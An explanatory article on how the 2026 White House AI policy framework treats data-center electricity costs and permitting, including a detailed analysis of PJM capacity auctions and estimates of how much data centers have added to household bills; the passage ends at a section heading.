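# Data-center electricity costs and permitting in the 2026 White House AI framework

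## What does the Framework ask Congress to do for communities?

The White House's 2026 *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (the Framework) is a short set of recommendations for legislation that President Donald Trump's administration sent to Congress on 20 March 2026. Its seven parts cover children, communities, copyright, free speech, innovation, the workforce, and the division between federal and state law. The second part, "Safeguarding and Strengthening American Communities", is mostly about data centers, the buildings full of specialized computers where companies train and run AI models.

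Data centers use a lot of electricity, and many people worry that they will end up paying for it, whether or not they live near one. The White House asks Congress to keep new data centers from raising household power bills. It also wants faster federal permits so that developers can generate power on site. Three shorter requests concern AI-enabled scams, national security agencies' understanding of the most capable AI models, and help for small businesses.

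### Where the Framework came from

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which mainly targeted state law. He argued that fifty different sets of state rules made compliance harder, particularly for start-ups, and that the country needed one "minimally burdensome" national standard. A president cannot repeal a state statute by executive order, so Trump did what he could without Congress. He told the Attorney General to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to deny some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws it judged onerous.

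He needed legislation for the rest. In Section 8 of the order, he directed David Sacks, then the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, and Michael Kratsios, the Assistant to the President for Science and Technology, to draft a legislative recommendation. The Framework is that recommendation.

Analysts at CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, count at least two failed attempts in Congress to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws, including by making certain federal funds conditional on states' compliance. The Framework offered hesitant legislators more. Trump's order had said that a national law should also protect children, respect copyright, prevent censorship and safeguard communities, and each of those aims got its own part of the Framework. CSET suggests that the child-safety part may be meant to make the limits on states easier to accept by putting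 popular, uncontroversial proposals first. The electricity recommendation could well serve the same purpose, though CSET does not say so. The White House's announcement, *President Donald J. Trump Unveils National AI Legislative Framework* (2026), acknowledged that some Americans felt uncertain about how AI would affect "their monthly electricity bill".

The Framework is not binding. As CSET points out, it is neither a regulation nor an executive order, and it contains no instructions to federal agencies. Any change to what data centers pay or how fast they get permits therefore depends on Congress. The White House wanted Congress to act quickly. Kratsios told Fox News that he hoped for a law "This year. As fast as we can", and that he expected support from both parties. The title of Bloomberg Government's report that day, *White House Unveils AI Legislative Plan for Skeptical Congress* (2026),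 suggests that it was less sure. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policy documents, still labeled the Framework "proposed" in a copy of its entry *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) collected on 1 July.

### The five recommendations

The framework's one-sentence recommendation on electricity asks Congress to make sure that "residential ratepayers" do not pay more for power "as a result of" the building and running of new AI data centers. A ratepayer is anyone who pays an electric utility's regulated prices, and "residential" limits the term to households. Utilities normally put restaurants, dentists' offices and machine shops in commercial or industrial classes with their own prices. If data centers pushed up those prices but not household prices, the White House's condition would still be met. This is a little odd in a passage that opens by promising to strengthen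 "American communities and small businesses". The announcement released the same day is broader and says the administration believes "ratepayers" in general should not pay for data centers, so quoting it as the recommendation would overstate what the White House asked for.

The word "new" would also exclude data centers that were already running when Congress passed a law, even if customers were still paying off the power lines a utility had built to serve them. It is unclear whether an extension to an existing site would count as new. The phrase "as a result of" means someone would have to show that a data center caused an increase in electricity prices. Prices also rise because of storms, fuel costs and the replacement of old equipment, among other reasons, and the White House does not say who would separate the data center's share from the rest or how.

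The sentence sets a demanding standard. Read literally, it allows no increase at all. It comes with no mechanism, only a reference to the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a voluntary commitment that seven technology companies had signed on 4 March. Kratsios told Fox News that the request was a call to "codify" the Pledge, or write it into law, and the law firm Mayer Brown read it the same way in *Trump Administration Issues Legislative Recommendations for a Federal Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026). But a law that holds companies to a list of payments would not guarantee that standard, because household bills might still go up even if a company made every payment on the list.

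The Framework also asks Congress to streamline federal permitting so that AI developers can build or buy "on-site and behind-the-meter power generation". Behind-the-meter power is produced and used on the customer's side of the utility's meter, for example by gas turbines next to the data center. The White House expects this to speed up construction and make the grid more reliable. It could also partly address the problem of bills, since a data center that makes its own power should need less from the utility. But the Framework would not require a developer to show that its neighbors' bills will stay flat before it gets the faster permit.

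The request covers only federal permits. A developer may also need zoning approval from a county, a state certificate for a power plant and, if the site will connect to the grid, an agreement with the local utility. Congress could do everything the White House asks for here without changing any of those requirements. However, state agencies issue most of the permits that the federal Clean Air Act requires, so federal changes to those permits would also affect applications that developers file with states.

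The White House asks Congress to "augment existing law enforcement efforts" against AI-enabled impersonation and fraud aimed at vulnerable people such as the elderly. In a typical case, a scammer uses software to imitate a grandchild's voice on the phone and beg for money. The request could mean more investigators, more money or better equipment. The recommendation includes no new crime and no duty for phone companies, banks or AI developers to block such calls. The announcement is again somewhat broader, referring to the federal government's "ability" to combat scams, which could include new legal powers. The White House does not request such powers in the Framework, though the wording does not rule them out.

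The national security recommendation is similarly modest. It asks Congress to ensure that the "appropriate agencies" have "sufficient technical capacity" to understand what frontier AI models (the most capable models at a given time) can do and what this means for national security. The agencies should also plan for potential concerns, partly by consulting the developers. Technical capacity means people who know the subject, computers to run tests on, and perhaps secure places to run them. The recommendation would not give agencies new legal power to demand a model from an unwilling company or delay a release. CSET observes that the risks of frontier models are not a major focus of the Framework, and it thinks this item is among those most likely to win support from both parties. Agreement is probably easier because the recommendation does not specify what the government may do about these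 models.

The last of the five is aid for small businesses that want to use AI, in the form of grants, tax incentives and technical assistance. Congress had begun work on assistance before the Framework came out. On 20 January 2026 the House voted 395 to 14 for the *AI for Main Street Act*, according to Senator Jon Husted's office in *Husted joins bill to help small businesses utilize AI* (2026). Under the bill, small business development centers, a national network of local advice offices, would train owners to use AI. It authorizes no new money, and as of June the Senate had not passed it, according to the tracking service BillTrack50. A second Senate bill does provide for grants, but they would go to organizations that run AI training, not to the businesses, as the Senate Commerce Committee explains in *Cantwell, Moran Reintroduce Bill to Help Small Business Leverage AI Tools*. Much of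 the practical help has come from AI companies. In June the firm Perplexity and the federal Small Business Administration began a $25 million program that offers $250 of credit each to up to 100,000 businesses with agency-backed loans, according to Nextgov/FCW's *SBA partners with Perplexity to launch $25M Main Street AI Accelerator* (2026). At that maximum, credit for Perplexity's own product accounts for the whole $25 million. The agency has also put an AI assistant on its website to guide owners through its programs, GovCIO Media & Research reported in *SBA Sees AI as the ‘Great Equalizer’ for Small Businesses*. On 30 September OpenAI announced in *Helping small businesses put AI to work* that it would support hands-on training through America's SBDC, which represents the advice centers.

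The second part opens with a general wish to protect communities from "harmful impacts", but the five recommendations address only one local effect of data centers, the electricity bill. None of them covers water use, noise or air pollution.

### What the states would keep

The seventh part of the Framework covers the main subject of Trump's order. The White House asks Congress to preempt, or override with federal law, state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". It says states should not regulate the development of AI, unduly burden people who use AI for something that would be lawful without it, or penalize AI developers when somebody else breaks the law with their models.

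The last of these bears on the request about scams. States would keep their general fraud laws and could enforce them against AI developers as well as users. If a swindler cloned a voice with a commercial product, the state could prosecute the swindler, but it is unclear whether it could also fine the company that made the product. The ban on penalties for a third party's conduct suggests not, though the exception for general fraud laws suggests that it might if the company's own conduct broke one of them. A bill would have to settle this. CSET complains more broadly that the three categories leave many questions unanswered.

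The important passage for data centers is an exception in which the White House asks Congress not to preempt state zoning laws or the states' authority over "the placement of AI infrastructure". Zoning is the power to decide what an owner may build on a piece of land, and in practice most states leave it to their counties and cities. The National Governors Association, in *The White House National Legislative Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, describes the exception as covering siting authority as well as zoning. So a developer could hold every federal permit it needs and still lose a county board vote on whether farmland may become a data center. That vote is often the best chance residents have to stop a project they oppose.

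Trump's order contained a broader exception. In it, he told his advisers not to propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on "AI compute and data center infrastructure", apart from generally applicable permitting reforms. The Framework mentions only zoning and placement. A state law that makes data centers report their water use, or pay a deposit before a utility builds a line for them, fits easily within the order's exception but less clearly within the Framework's. This may not matter much, because such a law regulates buildings and power supply, and a court would have to stretch the term "AI law" to cover it. But if a bill copied the Framework's list word for word, a determined developer could argue that it preempted such a law.

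It is unclear whether Congress will preempt anything. A more limited bipartisan proposal in the House in June 2026 would override state AI laws for three years, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*.

### Who sets the price of electricity

Congress cannot simply order household electricity bills to stay the same, because no single body in the United States controls them. Broadly, the Federal Power Act of 1935 leaves retail prices to the states and has the federal government regulate wholesale power and the long-distance grid.

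Most Americans buy electricity from an investor-owned utility, a private company that usually has a local monopoly on the wires. In return for the monopoly, the company accepts regulated prices. It submits its costs to the state utility commission, which decides which of them customers should pay, how much profit the company may earn on its investments, and how to divide the total among households, businesses and industry. A commission can protect households, or fail to, in this last step. A city council or an elected board usually sets prices for city-owned utilities and customer-owned cooperatives. In some states, households can choose the company that supplies their power, but the commission still regulates the charge for the local wires.

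The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates wholesale sales, in which a power plant or trader sells power to a utility that resells it to customers. It also regulates the transmission of power between states over long-distance, high-voltage lines. Households ultimately pay these costs. Once FERC approves a wholesale price, a state commission generally has to let the utility recover it from customers, so even a state that is strict with its own utilities can still see bills rise for reasons it does not control.

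In much of the country, a regional grid operator decides from minute to minute which power plants should run so that supply matches demand. It also runs the markets in which plants sell their power and plans new transmission lines, though it typically owns neither plants nor lines. The largest operator is PJM, which covers all or part of thirteen states and the District of Columbia, including northern Virginia, which has the world's greatest concentration of data centers. PJM's costs are spread over many states, so a data center in one state can affect bills in another, whose commission has no say over whether it gets built. FERC approves PJM's rules. Most of the Southeast and large parts of the West have no regional operator, so utilities there do this work themselves. Texas has a grid operator, but its main grid lies within the state and is largely outside FERC's jurisdiction.

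This division limits what Congress can do about the first recommendation. Congress can instruct FERC directly, but long practice and statute leave retail prices to the states. The main House bill on the subject, the Ratepayer Protection Act, would only require states to consider a way of charging data centers.

A watt measures how fast something uses electricity. A kilowatt is a thousand watts, and a megawatt is a thousand kilowatts. An average American household uses roughly 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year, or about 1.2 kilowatts on average over the year's 8,760 hours. One megawatt of steady demand therefore equals the average use of a little over 800 households.

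Utilities and regulators often apply special rules to a "large load", a customer with very high demand. The threshold is usually between 20 and 100 megawatts, about as much power as 17,000 to 83,000 households use. Some companies now plan sites of one gigawatt (1,000 megawatts), enough for more than 800,000 households, although few data centers draw their full rated power all the time.

The comparison is accurate for average demand but misleading for peak demand. A house running its air conditioner on a hot evening may draw several times its average, while a data center's demand changes much less over the day. Utilities have to build for the hours when total demand is highest, so a customer's share of the cost depends on how much it draws in those hours as well as its annual use.

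## How can a new data center change a household's electricity bill?

A household's electricity bill covers power and the wires that deliver it. A new data center can raise the cost of both, but it can also lower the household's bill if it pays enough toward the wires.

State utility commissions set charges for power lines, and for power plants in states where utilities own them, based on the utility's costs. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and colleagues, 2026), a literature review written with support from Google.org, describes the calculation. The commission multiplies the depreciated value of the utility's equipment by an approved rate of return, then adds operating costs such as fuel, maintenance and taxes. The utility may collect that total from its customers. Because it earns a return on equipment but usually none on power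 it buys from others, it has a financial incentive to build. Each new line adds to the total for decades, and households pay part of the added cost unless the commission charges it to someone else.

### Lines and substations

Some costs of connecting a data center are easier to assign than others. Kury (2026), in *It may be almost impossible to make data centers pay*, imagines a data center that opens 50 yards from a substation. The data center should clearly pay for the 50 yards of line. But the utility may also have to enlarge the substation, which other customers use, and it will probably spread that cost over all of them.

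The cost of long-distance transmission lines can spread across several states. In December 2023 PJM approved $5 billion of transmission projects, citing the retirement of power plants and the growth of data centers, mainly in Virginia. *Extracting Profits from the Public*, a Harvard study (Martin and Peskoe, 2025), describes how the cost was divided. PJM split half of it among utilities by their share of regional demand, and half by a computer simulation of who would benefit. Virginia's utilities received about half the cost and Maryland's about a tenth. Each state then used its own formula to divide its share among customers. Maryland's three investor-owned utilities put an average of 66% of transmission costs on households, and the larger of Virginia's two puts more than half on them. Neither step depends on who made the lines necessary, so a family in Maryland helps pay for lines that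 PJM planned partly for data centers in Virginia.

PJM reasons that a new regional line benefits everyone because it makes the grid more reliable and lets cheaper power through. Martin and Peskoe accept that there may be some such benefit, but they object that PJM designed the formula for lines that serve the public broadly, and that it fits badly when a few very large customers are the reason for building. Other customers also share the cost of shorter lines that connect data centers. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, found that data centers had to pay their own connection costs in just 5% of the PJM projects it examined, according to Energy Central's *The real cost of connecting data centers to the grid*.

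Suppose a utility spends $500 million on lines and substations for a data center, and customers owe 10% of that, or $50 million, each year to cover depreciation, the utility's return, taxes and upkeep. If a million households share the charge equally, each pays $50 a year, or a little over $4 a month. If the data center pays $30 million of the annual charge, the households split the remaining $20 million and each pays $20 a year. The data center's owner could then truthfully say that it spends $30 million a year on the grid, even though its neighbors' bills have risen.

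These figures are simplified. Businesses would normally carry part of the cost, and the annual charge would shrink as the equipment lost value.

### How a large customer can lower bills

Now suppose the data center pays $60 million a year. That covers the whole upgrade and leaves $10 million, which the commission can put toward costs that households were already paying, such as older power lines. Each household saves $10 a year, though perhaps only after the commission next reviews the utility's prices.

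A company might pay more than the cost of its own upgrade because a utility's standard prices include a contribution to the existing grid. Much of that grid's cost is fixed, and a grid sized for peak demand has spare capacity for most of the year, which a data center that runs day and night can use. Average prices tend to fall if a utility's sales grow proportionally faster than its costs, and to rise if costs grow faster, according to *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (Beer, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the consulting firm E3 that the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, paid for.

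A new data center can lower household bills, but the savings can be small. One study that Rivera Rivota and colleagues review estimated that a typical 100-megawatt data center paid about $3.4 million more in 2025 than it cost to serve. Spread over a million households, that is $3.40 each for the year. The estimate for PG&E, a large Californian utility, is higher: every gigawatt of new data centers could reduce household bills by 1 to 2%. Rivera Rivota and colleagues add that the 10 gigawatts in PG&E's pipeline could therefore cut bills by more than 10%. This seems optimistic. The estimate relies on PG&E's grid running at only 45% of its capacity on average, but an average is a poor guide to how much capacity is left on a hot evening. Each new gigawatt also uses up some of that spare capacity, and PG&E has to build more once it runs out.

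New plants and power lines have also become expensive to build. Rivera Rivota and colleagues point to higher equipment prices and expiring tax credits, which may make each unit of power cost more from new infrastructure than from the existing system. If a utility then charges everyone the same average price, serving the data center raises that price. However, a utility that was going to replace old plants anyway may welcome a large new customer to share the expense, even if the replacements are costly.

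### If the data center never arrives, or leaves

A "stranded cost" is money a utility has spent on equipment that its customers no longer need, or never needed. The utility usually still has a claim to recover it. If the data center that pays $60 million a year closes after five years and nobody takes its place, each household will have saved $10 a year, or $50 in all. It will then owe $50 a year for the unused lines, so the first year's charge cancels the whole saving. If the lines last 40 years and the charge stays level, the remaining 35 years of payments add up to $1,750 per household. If the data center that pays $30 million closes instead, each household's annual charge rises from $20 to $50.

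The data center may also never open, or may use much less power than its owner expected. Martin and Peskoe write that a developer looking for the fastest connection may ask several utilities for service, so the same project can appear in several forecasts. Utilities also have an incentive to forecast high demand, because investors like to hear about new construction. Kury thinks changes in technology could make some data centers obsolete after a year or two of operation, while Rivera Rivota and colleagues cite a report that puts the life of the plants and lines at 40 to 50 years.

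Customers of other utilities can also end up paying for lines built to serve data centers. AEP, a utility group with a large business in Ohio, proposed long contracts to protect its customers from data centers that cancel. Neighboring utilities protested that the contracts would not protect their own customers. If AEP built regional lines for data centers that never came, PJM, the regional grid operator, would still spread the cost across its region. AEP's share of regional demand would not have grown as expected, so its neighbors would have to pay more. States increasingly use minimum payments and exit fees to guard against early departures, but a state can impose such terms only on its own utilities' customers.

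### The price of capacity

In PJM and some other regions, power plant owners earn money both for the electricity they produce and for committing to be available when demand is highest. PJM sets the price of that commitment, called the capacity price, by auction well in advance. The July 2026 auction, for example, covered the year starting in June 2028.

Plant owners offer capacity at the lowest price they will accept, and PJM ranks the offers from lowest to highest. It also draws up a demand curve based on its forecast of peak demand plus a reserve margin, a buffer in case demand is higher than expected or plants break down. Every successful plant receives the price where the offers meet the curve, including those that offered to accept much less.

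A fairly small increase in demand can cost other customers a lot because it raises the price of all the capacity they buy. For example, a region might buy 100,000 megawatts of capacity at $100 per megawatt-day, for a total of $10 million a day. If new data centers add 1,000 megawatts of demand and the price rises to $110, the data centers pay the full market price for their own capacity, or $110,000 a day. Other customers' bills rise by a total of $1 million a day for the same capacity as before, which is about nine times what the data centers pay.

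A high price should attract new power plants, which would bring the price down. But a developer can often build a data center in one or two years, while a new power plant takes five years on average just to connect to the grid, according to Rivera Rivota and colleagues. PJM and the governors of its states have therefore agreed on a temporary price cap. In July 2026 the price reached the $325 cap, and PJM (2026) announced that it was still 6,831 megawatts short of what it needed for reliability. Without the cap, the price would have been $555, according to Modo Energy's *PJM's 2028/29 capacity auction*. The cap helps households for now, but PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) warns that it can reduce investment in new supply.

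PJM buys capacity to meet forecast demand, so customers can pay for capacity to serve data centers that do not exist yet. In November 2026, state consumer advocates and PJM's independent market monitor urged PJM to postpone its December auction until it had removed data centers from the forecast. They said customers could otherwise face billions of dollars in unnecessary costs (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

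The capacity price in most of PJM rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for the year beginning in June 2024 to about $270 for the next (PJM, *2025/26 Base Residual Auction Report*, 2024). For a household that accounts for 3 kilowatts (0.003 megawatts) of peak demand, the $241 increase adds about 72 cents a day, or about $22 a month, if its utility passes on the full amount.

The real figure could be higher or lower. The sum leaves out the reserve margin, so a household with 3 kilowatts of peak demand may need more than 3 kilowatts of power plant capacity. Simply adding the margin as a percentage would be wrong, because the auction price applies to accredited capacity, which is a plant's maximum output adjusted for how reliably it performs when the grid is under most strain. The sum also leaves out hedging. A utility that owns power plants, or has bought capacity at a fixed price under a long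 contract, is less exposed to the auction, and PJM (2025) notes that not all load pays the clearing price. Beer and colleagues attribute about half of the increase to growth in demand, mostly from data centers, and the rest to changes in market rules, plant retirements and other factors. On that estimate, roughly $11 of the $22 would come from growing demand.

### The price of energy and gas

The energy market works similarly, but hour by hour. The grid operator runs the cheapest plants first and adds more expensive ones until supply matches demand, and the last plant it needs sets the price for all of them. A data center increases demand in nearly every hour, so the operator will sometimes need a more expensive plant than before. A utility that runs its own plants outside such a market also has to use more expensive ones, and it generally passes the fuel costs on to customers.

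That last plant often burns natural gas, which produces 43% of US electricity. If data centers increase demand for gas enough to raise its price, electricity customers far from any data center and people who heat their homes with gas also pay more. Rivera Rivota and colleagues found that bills tend to rise faster when gas prices go up than they fall when gas prices go down, partly because of regulatory delays and utilities' fuel contracts.

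The cost of energy can matter as much as the cost of capacity. By August, PJM's wholesale costs for 2026 were running 46% above the previous year's, and Howland (2026) reported in *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs* that energy and capacity had both contributed to the increase. But power plants compete with other buyers for gas, and Rhodium Group's *Caught in the Current* (2026) lists rising exports of liquefied natural gas among the causes of volatile gas prices since 2021. Beer and colleagues expect the effect of data centers on wholesale prices to be temporary in many cases if developers can build new supply quickly, which depends on permits and grid connections.

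### Which costs did the data center cause?

A common proposal is that data centers should pay their "full incremental cost", meaning everything the utility would not have spent without them. To calculate this, someone has to judge what the utility would have built anyway.

In the example of the $500 million upgrade, the data center pays $30 million of the $50 million annual charge. If the utility would otherwise have built nothing, the data center pays $20 million a year too little. If the utility was already about to spend $300 million replacing worn-out equipment along the same route, the data center caused only $200 million of the spending, or $20 million a year, and it pays $10 million a year too much. The same payment for the same power line can therefore be too low or too high, depending on what the utility would have built anyway. This problem is common because much of the grid is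 old. Rhodium Group expects growing demand, the replacement of aging equipment and protection against extreme weather to keep spending high at the same time, and a single project can easily serve all three purposes.

Timing also makes it hard to determine how much of a project's cost a data center caused. In 2024 Virginia's largest utility applied to build a $23 million project for a data center, and the state commission's staff concluded that without the data center it "likely, if not certainly, would not be needed at this time". Such findings are rarely clearer, yet the utility still planned to recover the cost through its general transmission charges. The project might still have become necessary later, in which case the data center only caused the utility to spend the money early, which costs less than the whole project. The order in which customers arrive also matters, because one data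 center may use the last spare capacity on a line at no extra cost, while the next, though no larger, may require a new line.

Experts also disagree about how to measure cost. Martin and Peskoe describe disputes over whether to use the system's average cost or the cost of the next unit, and whether to measure it over the short or long term. A utility could use one measure when it sets general prices and another when it negotiates with a data center. Its customers would have trouble checking, since many such contracts are confidential.

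Utilities often divide costs according to how much electricity each customer uses when total demand is highest. A data center whose operators can predict that moment may avoid most of the charge by cutting its use for about an hour, as cryptocurrency miners have done in Texas, Kury says. This is partly fair, because lower peaks let the utility build less. But existing lines still cost the same, and other customers have to make up the difference.

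The cost of higher market prices is the hardest to assign to particular customers. In the auction example, the new data centers raised the price from $100 to $110, but any other 1,000 megawatts of new demand, such as from factories or air conditioners, would have done the same. Beer and colleagues distinguish between a cost shift, in which one group pays for costs that another group causes, and a general rise in prices, which can happen even if everyone pays a proper share. They found no quantitative evidence that other customers have subsidized data centers in the past. Data centers could still fail to meet the Framework's standard, which makes no exception for increases that come through the market.

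## How much have data centers raised household bills so far?

In PJM, data centers probably added about $10 a month to a typical household's electricity bill in the first half of 2026. That figure rests on disputed estimates by PJM's independent market monitor. The best national study found that inflation-adjusted electricity prices fell in the states where demand grew fastest, but its data end in 2024, before PJM's customers began paying the high prices for capacity.

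### PJM's recent auctions

According to PJM, its capacity auction prices ranged from $29 to $165 per megawatt-day for the seven delivery years that began between 2018 and 2024. The price then jumped from $29 in the last of those years to $270, an increase that looks especially steep because $29 was the lowest of the seven prices. The next three auctions all ended at the price cap.

Total charges rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in a single auction. Part of that increase is an accounting effect, because the market grew when Dominion, Virginia's largest utility, rejoined the auction that year after supplying its own capacity outside it.

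PJM has also stopped buying enough capacity at its auctions. It aims for a reserve of 20% above forecast peak demand, which should limit shortages to about one day in ten years. In December 2025 it missed its target for the first time, by about 6,500 megawatts, and in July 2026 it missed again by slightly more, with a reserve of 14.7%. PJM says this means thinner reserves and more risk, but not necessarily blackouts. In its report on the December shortfall, PJM blamed an "unprecedented surge in data center load" and supply-chain trouble.

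New supply has been small compared with the growth in data-center demand. New plants and upgrades to existing ones contributed 525 megawatts in the July auction, down from 774 in December's. Over the same two auctions, PJM's forecast of data-center demand grew by about 4,400 megawatts.

### The market monitor's estimate

Monitoring Analytics, PJM's market monitor, estimates the effect of data centers by recalculating each auction's price and total with the same power plant offers but without data centers in the demand forecast. It attributes the difference between the actual total and the recalculated one to data centers.

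Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) puts that amount at $6.3 billion for the July 2026 auction and $29.4 billion, or 46% of all charges, for the last four auctions combined. RTO Insider reported that the monitor attributed $9.3 billion to data centers for the first of the four and called their growth "the primary reason" for the tight market and high prices. Utility Dive reported $6.5 billion for the third. Subtracting these figures from the total leaves about $7.3 billion for the second.

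| Year beginning in June | Price per megawatt-day | Total charges | Attributed to data centers | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $29 | $2.2 billion | no estimate | no estimate |
| 2025 | $270 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion (63%) | $5.4 billion |
| 2026 | $329 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion (45%) | $8.8 billion |
| 2027 | $333 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion (40%) | $9.9 billion |
| 2028 | $325 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion (38%) | $10.1 billion |

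The data-center share falls even though forecast data-center demand nearly tripled over these four auctions, from 7,927 to 21,470 megawatts. The price cap explains much of this, because more demand cannot raise the price once it reaches the cap. PJM estimates that the July auction would have cost $29.7 billion without the cap. Subtracting the monitor's $10.1 billion from that gives a data-center effect of nearly $20 billion, rather than $6.3 billion. PJM's and the monitor's figures come from different models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the cap is preventing most of the increase that data centers would otherwise cause.

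Something other than data centers is also making capacity more expensive. The monitor's method implies that even without any data centers, capacity would have cost $10.1 billion in the latest auction, nearly twice as much as in the first of the four (last column).

Most of the $29.4 billion has not yet appeared on bills. Customers finished paying for the first of these years in May 2026 and were halfway through the second by early December. They have paid about $13 billion so far, based on the monitor's figures, and the rest is due by May 2029.

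Data centers also pay for capacity, so other customers don't bear all of the extra cost. Data centers account for about 13% of the peak demand that PJM forecast for the year beginning in June 2028. If they all open and pay 13% of the $16.4 billion, everyone else pays about $14.3 billion. Without data centers, everyone else would have paid $10.1 billion, so their extra cost is about $4.2 billion, or two-thirds of the headline figure. If some never open, other customers will have to cover more of the total.

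### Objections to the estimate

The monitor's rerun removes data-center demand and holds everything else constant. But if data centers had never come, some owners might have closed old power plants years ago, because low prices gave them little reason to keep running. Supply would then have been smaller and the price higher than in the rerun. PJM says its own simulation without the cap has the same weakness, because it does not know how plant owners would have changed their offers.

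A more serious difficulty is that several things changed at once. *Drivers of PJM's Capacity Market Price Surge and the DC Impact* (2025), by the consultancy Synapse Energy Economics, points to two supply-side causes of the high prices in the first expensive auction. PJM had adopted a stricter way of calculating how much capacity each plant can provide, and it had left out some plants that it was paying to stay open past their planned retirement. The organization that represents the region's state regulators estimated that leaving two such plants out of the following auction would add roughly $14.5 billion, Utility Dive reported, almost as much as the whole previous auction had cost. PJM now enters certain plants of this kind at a price of zero.

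These estimates cannot be added together, because they may count the same increase more than once. If three changes together push a market from surplus into shortage, reversing any one of them may bring back most of the old price, so an analyst who tests them separately will attribute most of the increase to each. The monitor's $9.3 billion is an estimate of how much lower costs would have been without data centers under the rules PJM was using, and it does not rule out that those rules also raised costs.

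PJM made a related complaint in October 2024, before the monitor published its data-center rerun. The monitor had blamed PJM's rules for part of the high price, and PJM (2024) replied that under the rules the monitor had recommended less than a year earlier, the auction would have ended at the maximum price across the whole region.

*Full of Cold Air* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, goes further and mainly blames the design of PJM's auction and the way PJM models supply and demand. SemiAnalysis spent six months reconstructing the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs, and estimates that errors in that model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. The firm sells access to its reconstruction, so it has some financial interest in the finding. Much of the $12 billion may also be the same money that the monitor attributes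 to data centers, since a model that overestimates the capacity needed adds more to costs when demand is already high.

Even the industry-funded estimate by Beer and colleagues attributes about half of the first price jump to growing demand. The monitor's figure of $9.3 billion equals about three-quarters of that year's increase in total charges. The dispute is over whether data centers caused half of a very large increase or well over half.

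### Paying for data centers that do not exist

Much of the estimated cost comes from forecasts. Of the $6.5 billion that the monitor attributed to data centers in the December 2025 auction, about $6.2 billion related to sites that were not yet complete. The split might have looked quite different if the monitor had removed existing data centers first and left the planned ones in, so it doesn't show that existing data centers have almost no effect. But the estimate does depend heavily on the accuracy of the forecast.

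After the December auction, PJM lowered its demand forecast for the year it had just bought capacity for, which reduced the expected shortage, according to Charles River Associates' *Grid under pressure*. PJM is now introducing a stricter review of the large customers that utilities include in their forecasts. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel, which represents the state's utility customers, notes in *Base Residual Auction for 2029/2030* (2026) that the timing is a problem, because PJM has scheduled the next auction for 9 to 15 December and usually doesn't complete its new forecast until February.

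On 27 November the consumer advocates of Ohio, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Delaware and Illinois asked FERC to postpone that auction (Liu, 2026, *PJM capacity auction opens December 9 as a delay request waits*). If it goes ahead, the price must be between $181.91 and $337.83. The price can therefore rise at most about 4% above July's, while a smaller forecast could in principle lower it by more than 40%.

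### From wholesale costs to a household bill

In the first half of 2026, wholesale power in PJM cost $114.50 per megawatt-hour, including capacity and transmission. The monitor calculates that it would have cost $103.40 without the effect of data centers on capacity charges. The difference of $11.11 is an increase of about 11%. If its utility passes on the full difference, an average household pays an extra $117 a year, or a little under $10 a month.

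This average is close to the $11 a month that growing demand accounted for in the earlier example of a household with 3 kilowatts of peak demand, but a household's actual share depends on how much power it uses at peak times and how much its utility is exposed to auction prices.

Forecasts of bills vary widely for the same reasons. FirstEnergy, which owns several utilities in the region, expected its customers' bills to rise by 11% to 20% in the year from June 2025, Utility Dive reported. Maryland's consumer advocate expected increases of 2% to 24%, depending on where in the state a customer lived. These figures cover the whole increase in capacity costs. If data centers caused between half and three-quarters of that increase, they would add about 6% to 15% to a FirstEnergy customer's bill.

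The further increase for the year starting in June 2026 was smaller. PJM expected it to add 1.5% to 5% to some customers' bills, and prices fell in two zones, according to Energy Central's *PJM's latest capacity auction* (2025).

The $11.11 excludes any effect of data centers on energy prices or transmission costs (Utility Dive, 2026). Both effects probably exist, and the monitor expects them to grow, but nobody seems to have measured them as carefully. Including them could put the true figure for the average household above $10 a month, though it could be below $10 if the critics of the monitor's method are right.

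### What else has raised bills

Much of the increase in electricity costs has causes other than data centers. PJM's wholesale cost rose by about $38 per megawatt-hour between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Capacity accounts for $13 of that and energy for more than $23.

Most of the increase in energy costs came in January 2026, when energy averaged $155 per megawatt-hour. That month accounts for a third of the half-year's wholesale bill. From February through June, energy averaged about $52, slightly more than the $49 average for the first half of 2025. Data centers use roughly the same amount of power each month, so they are unlikely to be the main cause of a one-month spike. Cold weather and expensive gas are more plausible causes. Data centers may still have made the spike worse, since a cold spell raises prices more when there is little spare supply.

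Plant retirements have also reduced supply. Coal plants offered 3,541 fewer megawatts of capacity in the July 2026 auction than in the previous one, mainly because of planned closures. Gas plants offered 5,550 megawatts more, but much of that increase came from PJM raising its estimate of how much each gas plant can be relied on to provide, rather than from new turbines.

Transmission costs rose by less than 6% over the year, so new power lines account for little of the latest increase in PJM. They could account for more later, because many of the lines planned for data centers are not yet in service.

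These wholesale figures don't include the cost of local power lines, which is a large part of most bills. Utilities are replacing old poles, transformers and cables whether or not a data center is nearby. On the Gulf Coast, customers often pay for storm repairs for years after a hurricane. In California, utilities charge customers for burying lines, clearing trees and other work to prevent wildfires. A household in either place may have seen its bill rise sharply for reasons that have little to do with data centers.

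### The national evidence

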